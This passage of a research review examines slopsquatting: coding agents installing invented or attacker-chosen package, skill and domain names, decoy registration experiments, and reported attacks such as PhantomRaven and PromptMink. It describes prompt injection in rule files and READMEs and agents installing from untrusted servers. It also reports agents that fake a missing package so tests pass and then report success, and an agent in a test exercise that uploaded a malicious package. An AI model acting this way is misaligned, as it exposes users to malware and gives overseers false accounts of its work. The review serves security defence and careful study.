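Part of the cause was a guide that ClawHub supplies to assistants, which uses the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as boilerplate. When the researchers gave this guide to six chat models outside OpenClaw, 48 of 60 answers dropped the word. After they rewrote the guide to avoid the word, 17 of 60 answers dropped it. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped it every time with either version.

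Looking up a skill protected agents less than looking up a repository. Three of the 14 skills had Chinese documentation. For a request in English, ClawHub's search ranked the researchers' English copy first and left the real skill out of the top ten results. A lookup can mislead an agent if an attacker can write the text that the search engine ranks.

To see what a malicious skill could do, the researchers installed one on their own machine and never published it. It sent the user's conversation to their server in every run. It also gave them control of the terminal in all ten runs for four of the five combinations of assistant and model, and in four of ten runs for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, which sometimes inspected the scripts and refused. The researchers multiply these rates by the rate of wrong installations to get 96% and 84% for the whole attack. Those figures combine results from two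 separate tests and depend on the chosen skills.

A second study, *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), examined nonexistent skills that agents recommend. Models repeated some invented skill names in up to 7.8 of 10 attempts, and the 500 most common names covered 57% of all invented recommendations in a test of seven set-ups. The researchers published a harmless skill on GitHub under a name that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reliably invented for one request. Claude Code recommended it again, and when they told it to go ahead, it searched GitHub, found their skill without being given an address, and installed it. This is a single case, and the user approved the installation.

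### Safeguards and the vendors' replies

The HalluSquatting researchers had approval from their institution's ethics board. The skills they published were working copies of the originals, so a stranger who installed one by mistake would have got what they wanted. They later removed the skills and deleted the repository, and they did not release the malicious skill. Their account of the repository test is less clear. They write in one passage that they briefly put the hidden instructions in the repository they had registered, and in another that they changed the files only on their own machine.

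Because the public copies were harmless, the experiments don't show whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected a malicious one. The researchers point out that others have found simple ways around such scans, and that one study found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

Most of the companies the researchers notified did not regard the problem as theirs. GitHub replied in February that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk comes from the agents. Cursor, OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenClaw said that the reports fell outside their security programmes, in OpenClaw's case because it treats anything a user chooses to install as trusted. Google filed a bug for its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that names altered by a model are a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest alternative names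 and tightening how assistants look up skills before installing them.

Each refusal has some logic. The model supplied a wrong name, the application ran the command, and the platform let someone register an unused account, as it is designed to do. But a user who reports the problem to one provider is likely to be told that another is responsible.

### Trend Micro's tests of coding agents

Sean Park (2025), a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, ran an earlier test of coding agents. Park had a language model write 100 web-development tasks and gave them to 11 models, all now superseded. Most answers named only real packages, but a few tasks produced two to four nonexistent ones each. Park then ran the ten worst tasks by hand in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Cursor, which had extra tools for searching the web and reading current documentation.

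Park reports that the coding agents roughly halved the rate of missing names compared with the models alone, and that Cursor did best, though no agent eliminated the problem. The results come from ten tasks that Park chose because models had done badly on them, so they can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary work.

The tasks were also flawed. Park had told the language model to write tasks that required libraries from the previous 12 months, and the model evidently made up some of the libraries. One published task names five libraries, each with a release date. Codex listed all five as requirements, but four were not on PyPI. The five published examples contain 11 missing names, 8 of which came from the task descriptions. In those 8 cases, the agents accepted a false name from the user, as the models did in the study by Dasu and colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how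 often agents make up names themselves.

One of the other three names followed the naming pattern of a real family of monitoring packages, and two belonged to JavaScript tools that Cursor had listed as Python packages. Park's program also treated import names as package names, which probably caused some false alarms.

Park gives one example that does not depend on those tasks. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool wrote a small web application that failed with an error when Park ran it, then recommended installing a package that did not exist. A developer eager to fix an error may be less careful about a package name.

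### Package choices in ordinary projects

Bagmar and Saraf ran a small control test that avoids the weaknesses of Park's. They gave agents a project that imported Celery, a well-known Python library for running background jobs, but did not say which package to install. All seven models worked out the right name in every run. Celery is an easy case because its import name and package name are the same, so the test shows only that agents do not invent names when the answer is obvious.

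In their main experiment, an attacker had planted wrong names and sources in a project's files. They tested nine combinations of a model and an application, including Claude Code, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor, and asked each only to set up the project. Obvious misspellings of popular packages fooled almost none of them, but names that only dropped or changed a hyphen worked more often. Cursor installed these in 28 of 30 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code in 11 of 30, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

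In 68 of the 91 runs in which an agent installed a package with the wrong name, it noticed the mistake afterwards. By then, a malicious package could already have run its code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did not check for a danger it could recognise. During set-up, it installed a malicious package from an untrusted server in all ten runs, then identified the package each time when the user casually asked for a security review.

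Agents were much less likely to detect an untrusted server than a wrong name. Most of the nine combinations installed packages from an unknown server whenever the project's documentation included instructions to do so. But they refused to install a package that an error message suggested, so they were more likely to follow a README than a program's output.

These tests also give clearer evidence than the repository experiments that the application affects whether an agent catches an untrusted server, though neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI was safer overall. With the same model and identical files, Claude Opus 4.8 caught a package server on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this difference to Claude Code's checkpoint before a command runs. When the untrusted server was on the public internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed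 it in all 10 runs in Claude Code and caught it in all 10 in Copilot CLI, which they attribute to security instructions in Copilot CLI's built-in prompt.

An agent can detect a misspelled package name by its resemblance to a popular package. This helps less against invented names, because few of those in the 2024 baseline were misspellings of popular packages.

An attacker who can tell an agent which package name to use doesn't have to wait for a model to invent one. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) hid text in rule files, the shared documents that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The text caused agents to replace a well-known package with one the attacker chose. The attack worked across many models and applications, including ones the researchers had not prepared it for. The detectors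 they tried either missed most of the attacks or raised too many false alarms.

Data from real projects exist only for a related question, how often agents choose versions of real packages with publicly known security flaws. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 package changes that agents and people had proposed in public projects. According to Bagmar and Saraf's summary, agents chose a flawed version in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. The study doesn't show how often agents add invented packages.

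### When the package cannot be found

When an agent installs packages, the user may not find out that a name is unregistered, because the agent may handle the error without mentioning it. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, describes tests of agents that set up other people's projects. Matter built four small projects, each of which needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a private server.

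The agents first tried to install the package normally, which could have exposed them to dependency confusion. When that failed, most of them wrote a fake package with the same name, just good enough to pass the project's tests, and the software running them reported success. The user would then have a project that appears to work, with no sign that a package is missing.

Most of the detailed results come from one model, Qwen3.5 Plus, in one system. It faked the package in all 16 runs when its instructions had no rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs when they did. Putting the rule in the project's documentation had almost no effect, partly because many agents never opened the file. Matter then built a simpler agent that received the rule directly and had a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested in it faked the package in any of the 16 runs.

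## Registration experiments: who claims invented names and who installs them

In most of the attack experiments on agents, the researchers set up the attack and also ran the agent that fell for it, so those tests can't show whether strangers would fall for it too. A researcher can find out by registering a harmless package under an invented name and counting the installs. This decoy registration also prevents attackers from claiming the name for as long as the researcher holds it.

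A researcher who registers an invented name with an empty package has only the registry's download count as evidence. If the package contacts the researcher's server during installation, the researcher can also learn whose network the machine is on and which program started the install, but this means running code on the computers of people who never agreed to take part.

### What a download count includes

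Registries count downloads of a package's files no matter who or what requests them. Some requests come from developers. Others come from mirrors, which are servers that keep copies of a registry, and from security companies' scanners, which fetch new packages to inspect them. Automated builds, which assemble and test a project every time someone changes its code, add more because they often reinstall every package. One busy project can therefore add dozens of downloads a day, while a large company that keeps its own copy of the package may add only one.

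Charlie Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, studied commands that begin with `npx` in *npx Confusion* (2026). `npx` runs a tool from an npm package and downloads the package first if the computer doesn't have it. In July 2025, Eriksen typed an `npx` command from a project's documentation and got an error because nobody had ever published a package by that name. He then searched npm for other documentation and scripts with the same fault, and by the end of January 2026 he had claimed 128 of the missing names. Each version of a package he published got 60 to 100 downloads from mirrors and scanners alone, which are background noise in the download counts.

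The 128 packages had 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79% of the total. The table shows five of the 128.

| Name Eriksen claimed | npm packages that refer to it | GitHub search results | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | 23 | 650 | 48,356 |
| `cucumber-js` | 28 | 856 | 32,110 |
| `styleguidist` | 246 | 286 | 805 |
| `mikro-orm-esm` | 0 | 80 | 314 |
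| `git-scripts-pre-push` | 126 | 133 | 93 |

The number of places that mention a name is a poor guide to how many people will install it. `git-scripts-pre-push` appeared in 126 npm packages, but its 93 downloads are no more than scanners alone would produce.

The downloads in the headline total were also spread unevenly across the packages. Eriksen gives separate figures for 14 packages, the same number he claimed in July. The remaining 114, the same number he published in January, share about 13,400 downloads, or roughly 117 each, which is barely above the noise. Daily downloads peaked at 4,236 on 16 January. He presents that peak as growing use, but scanners fetching his new packages probably account for much of it.

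Other evidence suggests real use. Downloads dipped in late December, when developers run fewer builds but scanners keep running. Downloads of the three most popular names also stayed far above any plausible level of noise. Eriksen estimates that an attacker holding these names could have compromised about 4,000 machines a week. That figure counts every download as a different machine, though he concedes that a build system may request the same package repeatedly.

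There is no evidence that a model invented any of these 128 names. Many are mistakes a person could easily make. For example, users of the testing tool Cucumber type `cucumber-js` to run it, but the package is called `@cucumber/cucumber`. A wrong name can thus get tens of thousands of downloads without AI being involved, and a decoy registered under a name that models do invent will also get downloads from people's own mistakes.

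### An empty package with 30,000 downloads

The best-known decoy has this problem. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers a tool that users run by typing `huggingface-cli`. At the time of the experiment, the correct install command was `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. In Lanyado's tests for his 2024 follow-up, models instead produced `pip install huggingface-cli`, which named a package that did not exist.

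He published an empty package under that name and another, as a control, under the name `blabladsa123`. Nobody would look for the control, so its downloads had to come from mirrors and scanners, and he could use them to estimate how many of the first package's downloads were noise. In three months the first package received more than 30,000 downloads that he calls authentic.

Lanyado does not publish the control's count or explain how he adjusted for it, but the adjustment would hardly matter if the noise were the size Eriksen reports. A control corrects for programs that fetch every new package, but not for a build system that installs `huggingface-cli` every night because somebody once put it in a settings file.

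*Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024 and describes their cause as unclear. Even this figure is far above the noise, but the uncertainty about the cause is serious, because a developer who knows the command `huggingface-cli` might well guess that the package has the same name, as Cucumber's users evidently do.

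Some developers would have installed Lanyado's package by following documentation that gave the wrong command, without asking a model. Lanyado searched GitHub and found that several large companies used or recommended the package. Alibaba's researchers had put the command in the installation instructions for a project called GraphTranslator. It is unknown whether they had taken it from a model.

A news report preserved in the AI Incident Database says that developers installed the package thousands of times because of AI's bad advice. Lanyado's data can't support that, because a download count doesn't record where the user found the name. The experiment shows heavy demand for a name that models also suggested. An attacker could exploit that demand whatever its source, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the danger came from models.

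`huggingface-cli` is also an unusual invented name because it is the command people type to run a popular tool. Most of the names in the prompting experiments have no such link to a real product, so far fewer people would probably install a decoy published under one of them.

### One invented command in 237 repositories

Eriksen's next decoy had a much clearer link to a model. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (2026), he describes claiming the npm name `react-codeshift` on 14 January 2026. The name combines those of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. He traced it to a single change to a GitHub repository on 17 October 2025 that added 47 AI-written agent skills. At least two contained instructions to run `npx react-codeshift`, and Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed the skills.

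By the time he claimed the name, 237 repositories contained the command. Almost all were copies of the original repository, and about 100 had the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone else had translated it into Japanese. None was a well-known project.

The name is apparently in 237 repositories because a model wrote it once and people copied it. A new model version may stop producing an invented name, but a name in a skill file stays there until somebody edits the file, whichever model reads it.

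Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the day he published it, which is normal noise. Over the next five days it had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3. He says a package nobody wants gets no downloads after the first day, and concludes that the later ones came from agents carrying out the skills.

That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is weak. Twelve downloads in five days could also come from a few curious people or a slow scanner. Eriksen did not publish a control package for comparison, and a download count can't show whether an agent ran the command. His evidence that the name spread is stronger, since anyone could confirm it by searching GitHub.

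The confirmation prompt that `npx` shows before installing a new package offers little protection. It includes the package's name and version, but not its publisher or publication date. Eriksen expects most people to press "y" out of habit, and agents to do the same.

### Dead names in companies' own documentation

In August 2026 researchers at Pandex, an Israeli start-up, reported a decoy experiment that could identify agents directly. They examined llms.txt files, which websites publish for AI agents. The file summarises the site in plain text and, for a software product, often includes the install commands. A longer version is called llms-full.txt.

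The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes the main figures from a news report. The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms, and found 8,265 of these files. On 120 of the domains, about 2%, at least one file referred to a package or domain that nobody had registered.

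The Russian magazine Xakep reports in *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) that the 120 sites had 227 such instructions in total. Tom's Hardware reports slightly different totals of 8,565 files and 237 references in *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. The packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI, npm and Rust's crates.io. Some of the domains had expired, and others were abandoned addresses on shared hosting platforms such as Vercel and Netlify.

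In these cases the company's published documentation gave the wrong name, and an agent that ran the command had copied it correctly. Some companies had mistyped the name, renamed or moved the package, or named one they had not yet published. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* adds that some documentation may itself contain names invented by a model, but nobody has counted how much. The finding is therefore evidence about wrong names in general, as Eriksen's `npx` names are.

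A real company can write the instruction in good faith, and the danger comes later, when someone else claims the name. In remarks that a reader reposted on Schneier's blog, Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, contrasts this with prompt injection, where an attacker plants the instruction.

To see who would follow the instructions, the researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server. A few dozen more followed, some at other Fortune 500 companies and some at start-ups. Each report listed the chain of programs that had led to the install. The chains included coding agents, among them Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

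This is better evidence than any download count, because it identifies the program that started the install. The speed of the first arrivals is weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that the first came four minutes after the packages went live, but it could have been a scanner, since some scanners run the code they fetch. Sophos, a security company, describes an unintended demonstration during a test exercise. Claude found a document that told developers to install a package missing from PyPI, wrote a malicious version and uploaded it to the real registry. The package was up for about an hour and reached 15 systems, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to analyse them.

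The chain of programs also doesn't show which page the agent had read. A wrong name in an llms.txt file may also appear in the company's ordinary documentation. Most llms.txt files seem to go unread. Common Crawl (2026), which maintains a public archive of the web, cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing-software company Ahrefs, in which 28% published such a file and 97% of those files were never requested. Software documentation is probably an exception, because coding agents go there for install instructions, but some of the Pandex arrivals may have come by other routes.

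In their own tests, the researchers also asked agents to use all of a company's documentation to build and run a project with its software. The request mentioned neither llms.txt nor any package. GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the decoy at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, at a medium effort setting, did so 30% of the time. Tom's Hardware links the high rates to the greater independence of newer models. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests relied on a project's documentation in much the same way.

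An unknown person had already registered one of the unclaimed names and put malware there. The name came from an `npx` command in the file of Clerk, which sells login systems for websites, and the package had been missing from npm. According to Xakep, Clerk corrected the file after the researchers reported it, and explained that users were safe if they already had the command from its real package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`. `npx` looks for a command on the user's own computer before it checks the registry, so the risk was to users who didn't have the command installed. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*, a Bosnian news report, says it is not known whether the malware infected anyone.

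### Names that outsiders cannot claim

The decoys described so far use names that a researcher chose because they looked promising. Measuring how often anyone registers an invented name requires tracking a whole list of them, including many that nobody can claim.

Attackers can't claim every invented name. In his 2024 tests, Lanyado found many in Go and .NET that an attacker couldn't use. Go has no central registry, so its package names are addresses, and many of the invented ones pointed to a GitHub account or domain that already had an owner. The .NET registry reserves prefixes such as "Microsoft" and "Google" for those companies. npm refuses names that look too much like existing ones, and it turned down several that Eriksen tried to claim. That rule is meant to stop typosquatting, and it didn't prevent him from claiming 128 others.

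### How many of 2,282 invented names found an owner

Churilov tracked the 2,282 distinct package names that five models had invented in his April 2026 experiment. He registered none himself, but by early November others had claimed 25 of them (1.1%), 22 on PyPI and 3 on npm.

He could also test whether publishing a list of such names encourages people to register them, because he had accidentally published one. On 29 April he privately sent PyPI's security staff and Socket his list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day he put the list in a public code repository, and a copy went into an open archive. He noticed the mistake on 23 July and removed the list from the current files in August, but it stayed in the repository's history and the archive until 7 November. Someone else's public copy still exists.

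Because of the leak, the 104 names that all five models invent had been public and the other 2,178 had not, so the two groups could be compared. Thirteen of the public names had also appeared in earlier versions of the paper. Churilov preregistered his definitions and main test, writing them down before he looked anything up in the registries, which makes it harder to choose a method that gives a desired answer. He kept the plan in a private repository on his own machine, so readers have to trust its date. He also logged 20 later changes to the plan, 13 of them before the first lookup.

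For the main test he compared the public names with the unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, since these most resembled the public names. He kept only names that had a counterpart of similar length and frequency in the other group. People had registered none of the 87 public names that remained and two of the 101 unpublished names. Chance could easily produce this difference.

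The groups are too small to rule out a modest effect. The test could reliably detect only a jump from about 1% to about 10.5%. If publication had doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, a sample of 87 names would still contain no registrations about one time in six. Churilov says his 95% interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but that figure depends on the two registrations in the small comparison group. When he compared all the public names with all the unpublished ones, 1 of 104 and 24 of 2,178 were registered, and the interval extended to an increase of 4.2 points.

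The exposure was also slight. The archive copy had 20 downloads, and Churilov doesn't know who read the repository. His result is reassuring about an obscure leak, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a list reached a wide audience or circulated among criminals.

The 1.1% is hard to interpret for a different reason. Many invented names are sensible package names that developers will sometimes choose without having seen a model's answer. To separate these coincidences from slopsquatting, Churilov would have needed a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had produced. Without one, the 1.1% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these names that slopsquatters claimed in about six months.

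He judged the new packages almost entirely from the registries' records. Of the 24 in the unpublished group, 22 contain files he did not inspect, and one is an empty package whose publisher says it is reserving the name. The last is a placeholder that npm put up after removing malware, which somebody had uploaded after the models produced the name. Only one name from the public list was newly registered, and it had appeared in version two of his paper. Somebody registered it 47 days after he submitted that version, and the package contained only a description file.

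A registration alone doesn't show why someone claimed a name, and even a malware label can be misleading. OpenSourceMalware, a site that reports on harmful packages, says that 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV, a public database of security problems, between October 2024 and January 2025 came from researchers seeking rewards for finding weaknesses. Anyone who counted only registrations would take Lanyado's and Eriksen's empty packages for successful slopsquatting.

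Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before his experiment. Thirteen were on npm, where they already led to the registry's placeholders. The other ten had been on PyPI, and their packages are gone. Not all of these names are inventions in the usual sense, because a package once existed under each of them. A model may have learned a name from web pages about the malware, or the model and the attacker may have come up with the same plausible name independently.

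An outsider can't publish under a name that npm holds with a placeholder package, so a user who installs it on the model's advice gets a useless package but no malware. The ten PyPI names are safe only if PyPI blocks their reuse. Its security staff keep a list of prohibited names, but Churilov does not report whether these ten are on it.

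## Reported attacks and how well they are attributed

Although a registration seldom shows why someone claimed a name, security companies have described several real attacks as slopsquatting or phantom squatting. For either label to be right, three things have to be true:

1. Models produced the name before the attacker registered it.
2. The attacker chose the name because models produce it.
3. Victims reached the package or site through a model.

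Attributing an attack to a name invented by a model requires separate evidence that the model produced the name before the attacker registered it, that the attacker registered it for that reason, and that the victim got it from a model. Dated answers from a model can establish the order. If nobody saved any, an investigator can test an older model whose training data ended before the registration. A newer model is less reliable because it may have learned the name from reports about the attack or from older malware, as may have happened with some of the names Churilov collected. The attacker's reasons are hard to establish without notes, chat logs or an admission. To show that the victim got the name from a model, an investigator needs the conversation or the agent's log.

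The origin of a malicious package's name affects which defences work, though not how much damage the package does. A model that invents fewer names would hinder slopsquatters but wouldn't help a developer who misremembers a name. None of the best-known cases meets all three conditions.

| Reported case | Did models produce the name first? | Did the attacker choose it for that reason? | Did victims come through a model? |
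|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomRaven, npm packages (2025–2026) | No test reported | No evidence | Asserted without evidence |
| Mass upload to npm (August 2026) | No test reported | No evidence | None reported |
| Domains on Unit 42's watch list (2026) | Yes, in most cases | No evidence | None reported |
| Fake Wells Fargo page (2025) | No, the page already existed | No evidence | A search engine recommended it, but no victim is known |
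| PromptMink, npm packages (2025–2026) | No, the packages already existed | No evidence | Apparently, in two known cases |

### PhantomRaven

In October 2025 Koi Security, a company that monitors what software does when it runs, reported 126 malicious npm packages from a single publisher and named the campaign PhantomRaven. The packages had been appearing since August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that they were downloaded 86,434 times in total.

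Each package contained only a few lines of code that printed a greeting. But its settings file listed a second package by web address instead of by name, so npm fetched that one from the publisher's own server during installation. A script in the second package then ran automatically and sent back email addresses and details of the machine and the company's build system. npm's website showed the original package as having no dependencies, and scanners that examined only the files on npm found nothing wrong.

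Koi says the publisher chose the names to exploit AI models' tendency to invent packages. It gives three examples, including `unused-imports`, which a model might suggest in place of the real `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. But Koi does not report asking any model for package names, so it hasn't shown that models produced even these three. The test would be easy to run, since Koi published all 126 names and open models from before August 2025 are still available.

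Names like these also have a simpler explanation. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, has long let developers leave out the `eslint-plugin-` prefix in its settings files. Babel, which converts JavaScript for older browsers, does the same with its own prefix. A project that uses `eslint-plugin-unused-imports` may therefore mention only `unused-imports` in its settings, and a developer who sees an error about it may install a package with that shorter name.

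Misal and Raj (2026), of Endor Labs, another security company, explain some of the names in a similar way in *The Return of PhantomRaven*. They found 88 more packages from the same publisher, uploaded between November 2025 and February 2026. They think the publisher was betting that developers would forget a prefix. They still call this slopsquatting, but they use the word for any plausible name that nobody has claimed, whether or not a model invented it. Models learn from the same settings files, so they may well make the same mistake as people. In that case the publisher's names and the models' inventions would overlap even though neither came from the other.

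Other names suggest dependency confusion. Eighteen of Koi's 126 begin with a prefix that looks like an organisation's, such as `@gitlab-lsp`, and several more, such as `pensions-portals-fe`, look like a company's internal projects. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) adds 83 packages to the list and describes the names as imitating organisations such as Adobe and Airbnb. It does not mention names invented by AI. The publisher released one of these packages, `petstore-integration-test`, as versions 1.0.0, 1.0.3 and 99.0.0. The jump to 99.0.0 would be pointless for slopsquatting but makes sense for dependency confusion, because package managers often install the highest version they find. Microsoft (2026) describes a separate dependency confusion campaign of 33 npm packages that used the prefixes of nine organisations.

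The publisher's motive is also in dispute. The day after Misal and Raj published their findings in March 2026, they added that the packages allegedly came from a known security researcher. The publisher then contacted them and denied any malicious intent. By this account, the packages collected so much data to prove to companies that their build systems were vulnerable, possibly for a bug bounty, the reward some companies pay for such reports. One of the account names on Koi's list contains "hackerone", the name of a large bug-bounty platform, which is consistent with this explanation.

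Misal and Raj softened their wording and noted that no actual passwords or keys appeared to have left any machine, although Koi had reported that npm and GitHub credentials were stolen. They still object that the packages were never labelled as research and that the publisher used more than 50 disposable accounts. In late April 2026, OSV's public database of security problems still described one of the packages as malicious (*MAL-2026-1560*, 2026).

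Claims that a package is part of security research are sometimes true. Snyk's *Targeted npm dependency confusion attack caught red-handed* (2022) reports that an apparent attack on npm was an exercise run by the security firm CodeWhite for its clients. But attackers can pose as researchers. SC Media's *Malicious npm package targets Twilio developers with data-harvesting attempts* describes a package, uploaded in August 2026, that presented itself as an authorised probe for the communications company Twilio. A later version collected Twilio account credentials.

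Koi also says it found victims who had installed PhantomRaven packages on an AI's recommendation, but it doesn't say how it knew about the recommendation. The download figures don't help confirm the claim, because they average only about 690 per package, and Eriksen found that mirrors and scanners alone account for 60 to 100 downloads of every version.

### The August 2026 flood of npm packages

In August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the attack slopsquatting in its headline, but the article says the names may instead be randomly generated misspellings. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, calls the method typosquatting. According to The Hacker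 News (2026), the attack may be the successor to a dependency confusion campaign from April.

Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* has the most useful evidence on the package names. The attacker seems to have built them automatically by combining terms such as `bigops` and `bnpl` ("buy now, pay later") with other words, as in `dolyame-boxy-desktop-bnpl-card-gallery`. Dolyame is a Russian service for paying in instalments, and the malware contains the addresses of Russian financial companies. Many of the packages also have version numbers beginning with 35, which is high for new software.

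The names look more like attempts to match the internal packages of a few companies than names taken from a model's answers. Neither OpenSourceMalware nor Sonatype reports asking a model for any of them.

### Domains that Unit 42 predicted

Unit 42 has better evidence on timing because it recorded the domains that its two models invented, then watched for new registrations. It describes six domains that attackers used.

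| Organisation imitated | How the domain name ends | When the attacker registered it |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's online marketplace (Montana Empire) | Not published | 23 days after the models produced it |
| National postal service | `post-app` | 51 days after |
| Sports betting company | `-login` | 45 days after |
| Competing betting company | `-es` | 40 days after |
| Regional European bank | `empresas` ("companies") | 35 days after, as a re-registration |
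| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | `business` | 11 months before |

A seventh domain appears without a description in a list of addresses for defenders to block. It may account for the 18-day lead time that is the shortest in Unit 42's summary, since the shortest among the described cases is 23 days.

Unit 42 counts each lead time from the day its own program first produced the domain. If it had run the program a month earlier, every lead time would be a month longer. The figures therefore measure how much warning Unit 42 had, not how quickly attackers act on domains that models invent.

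It is also unclear how often Unit 42's predictions come true. Its watch list has about 250,000 domains, though that total doesn't fit its own breakdown of addresses. The seven registrations it reports would be about one in 36,000. The true number is probably higher, because Unit 42 presents the seven as examples and removes domains that turn out to be harmless, such as those the brand itself registers. It does not publish the total number of registrations or the number of domains removed.

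Criminals could have thought of most of these names without a model. Adding a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand is an old phishing technique, called combosquatting, that is still common. Jungco (2026) reports in *186 Fake AI Domains Tied to ClickFix, Search Hijacks* that the security company Island found 186 domains imitating AI brands. A list of 250,000 plausible domains for 913 brands is bound to include some that phishers choose for themselves. Like Churilov, Unit 42 has no comparison group to separate these coincidences from names chosen because a model produced them.

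An attacker registered the UAE bank domain on 1 April 2025 and used it to collect company logins. Unit 42's program produced the same domain 11 months later. Unit 42 treats this as confirmation that models and attackers arrive at the same names. It is equally good evidence that attackers can find such names without a model, although this attacker may have used an earlier one.

Unit 42 also says that both of its models came out before anyone registered the malicious domains, so the models can't have learned the domains in training. That is wrong for the UAE domain, since one of the models was released in June 2025. The training data had probably ended before April, but two of the six domains had been registered before, so the models may have seen those two in training rather than invented them.

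Montana Empire is the strongest case. On 8 March 2026 the models produced the domain repeatedly, even at the lowest temperature. An attacker registered it on 31 March, then put up an imitation of the postal service's marketplace that captured card payments, bank transfers and identity details. An archive left on the server contained the project folder of an AI coding assistant. According to its logs, the attacker had used the assistant to copy real shop pages, write the server code and build a control channel on Telegram.

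Unit 42 concludes from this that the attacker and Unit 42's own program both arrived at the domain through a model's prediction. But the logs, as Unit 42 describes them, concern the building of the site, and it doesn't report any exchange in which the assistant suggested the domain. The attacker may have used AI to write the code but chosen the domain without it.

Unit 42 also doesn't report any victim who reached one of these sites from a chatbot. Phishers usually send out links by email or text message, and these may have done the same. Later accounts are less careful. Kumari writes in *What is AI squatting?* that victims visit phantom domains because an assistant they trust recommended them. The OECD's list of AI incidents includes a machine-written entry, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, which says that models' inventions have already led to credential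 theft. The entry bases this on the fact that attackers have built and used phishing kits, but that doesn't show that a model led anyone to a phishing site.

The Montana Empire case is useful to defenders regardless of how the attacker chose the name. Unit 42 noticed the registration on the day it happened because the domain was already on its list.

### Models that recommended something real

The other well-known cases have better evidence that a model played a part, but they did not involve invented names. According to SC Media, Perplexity cited the fake Wells Fargo page as its first source, so its search had evidently found the page online. Rashid blames the AI rather than manipulated search results, but Perplexity's answers depend on search. He does not report any customer losing money this way.

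Rashid also reports that at least five developers copied code for a fake Solana API into their public projects. The API was apparently the one that ChatGPT gave to the trader in 2024. Some of the projects show signs that their developers used AI coding tools such as Cursor, but the developers may have copied the code directly from GitHub, where the scammers had published dozens of projects under accounts with convincing histories. The trader's conversation with ChatGPT is much better evidence of a language model's involvement, because it shows that ChatGPT supplied the address.

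The clearest case involving coding agents is PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes the campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs followed for seven months and which included 60 packages and more than 300 versions. The attackers published bait packages that offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code, but depended on other packages that stole passwords, wallet keys and, in later versions, whole projects. When npm removed one of the malicious packages in October 2025, the attackers released an identical one under a new name the same day and made the bait depend on it, so the bait could keep building a reputation.

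Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, because the servers and methods match those of the group's earlier attacks. He thinks the real targets may have been coding agents, because the bait packages came with long documentation praising how well they did a particular job, which would make them look ideal to an agent searching for such a package. Attackers can also test their documentation on the same model their victims use before publishing it, which they can't do when the target is a person.

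ReversingLabs found two uses of one of the bait packages. In January 2026 an AI agent wrote on Moltbook, a forum for such agents, that it had chosen the package for a function it needed. On 28 February a change to an automated crypto-trading project added the same package, and the project's history lists Claude Opus as co-author of the change. This shows that Claude took part, but not whether Claude or the developer picked the package.

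Two cases are also weak evidence for Pezo's statement that the packages fooled agents more often than people. In *Mapping The Contagious Trader Delivery Network*, Rizzo studied a wider set of North Korean packages that includes PromptMink and found them in more than 100 GitHub repositories, with promotion on social media. The attackers were evidently trying to attract human developers too.

In PromptMink the attackers chose the names and persuaded models to use them, which is the reverse of slopsquatting.

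### Attacks reported since September 2026

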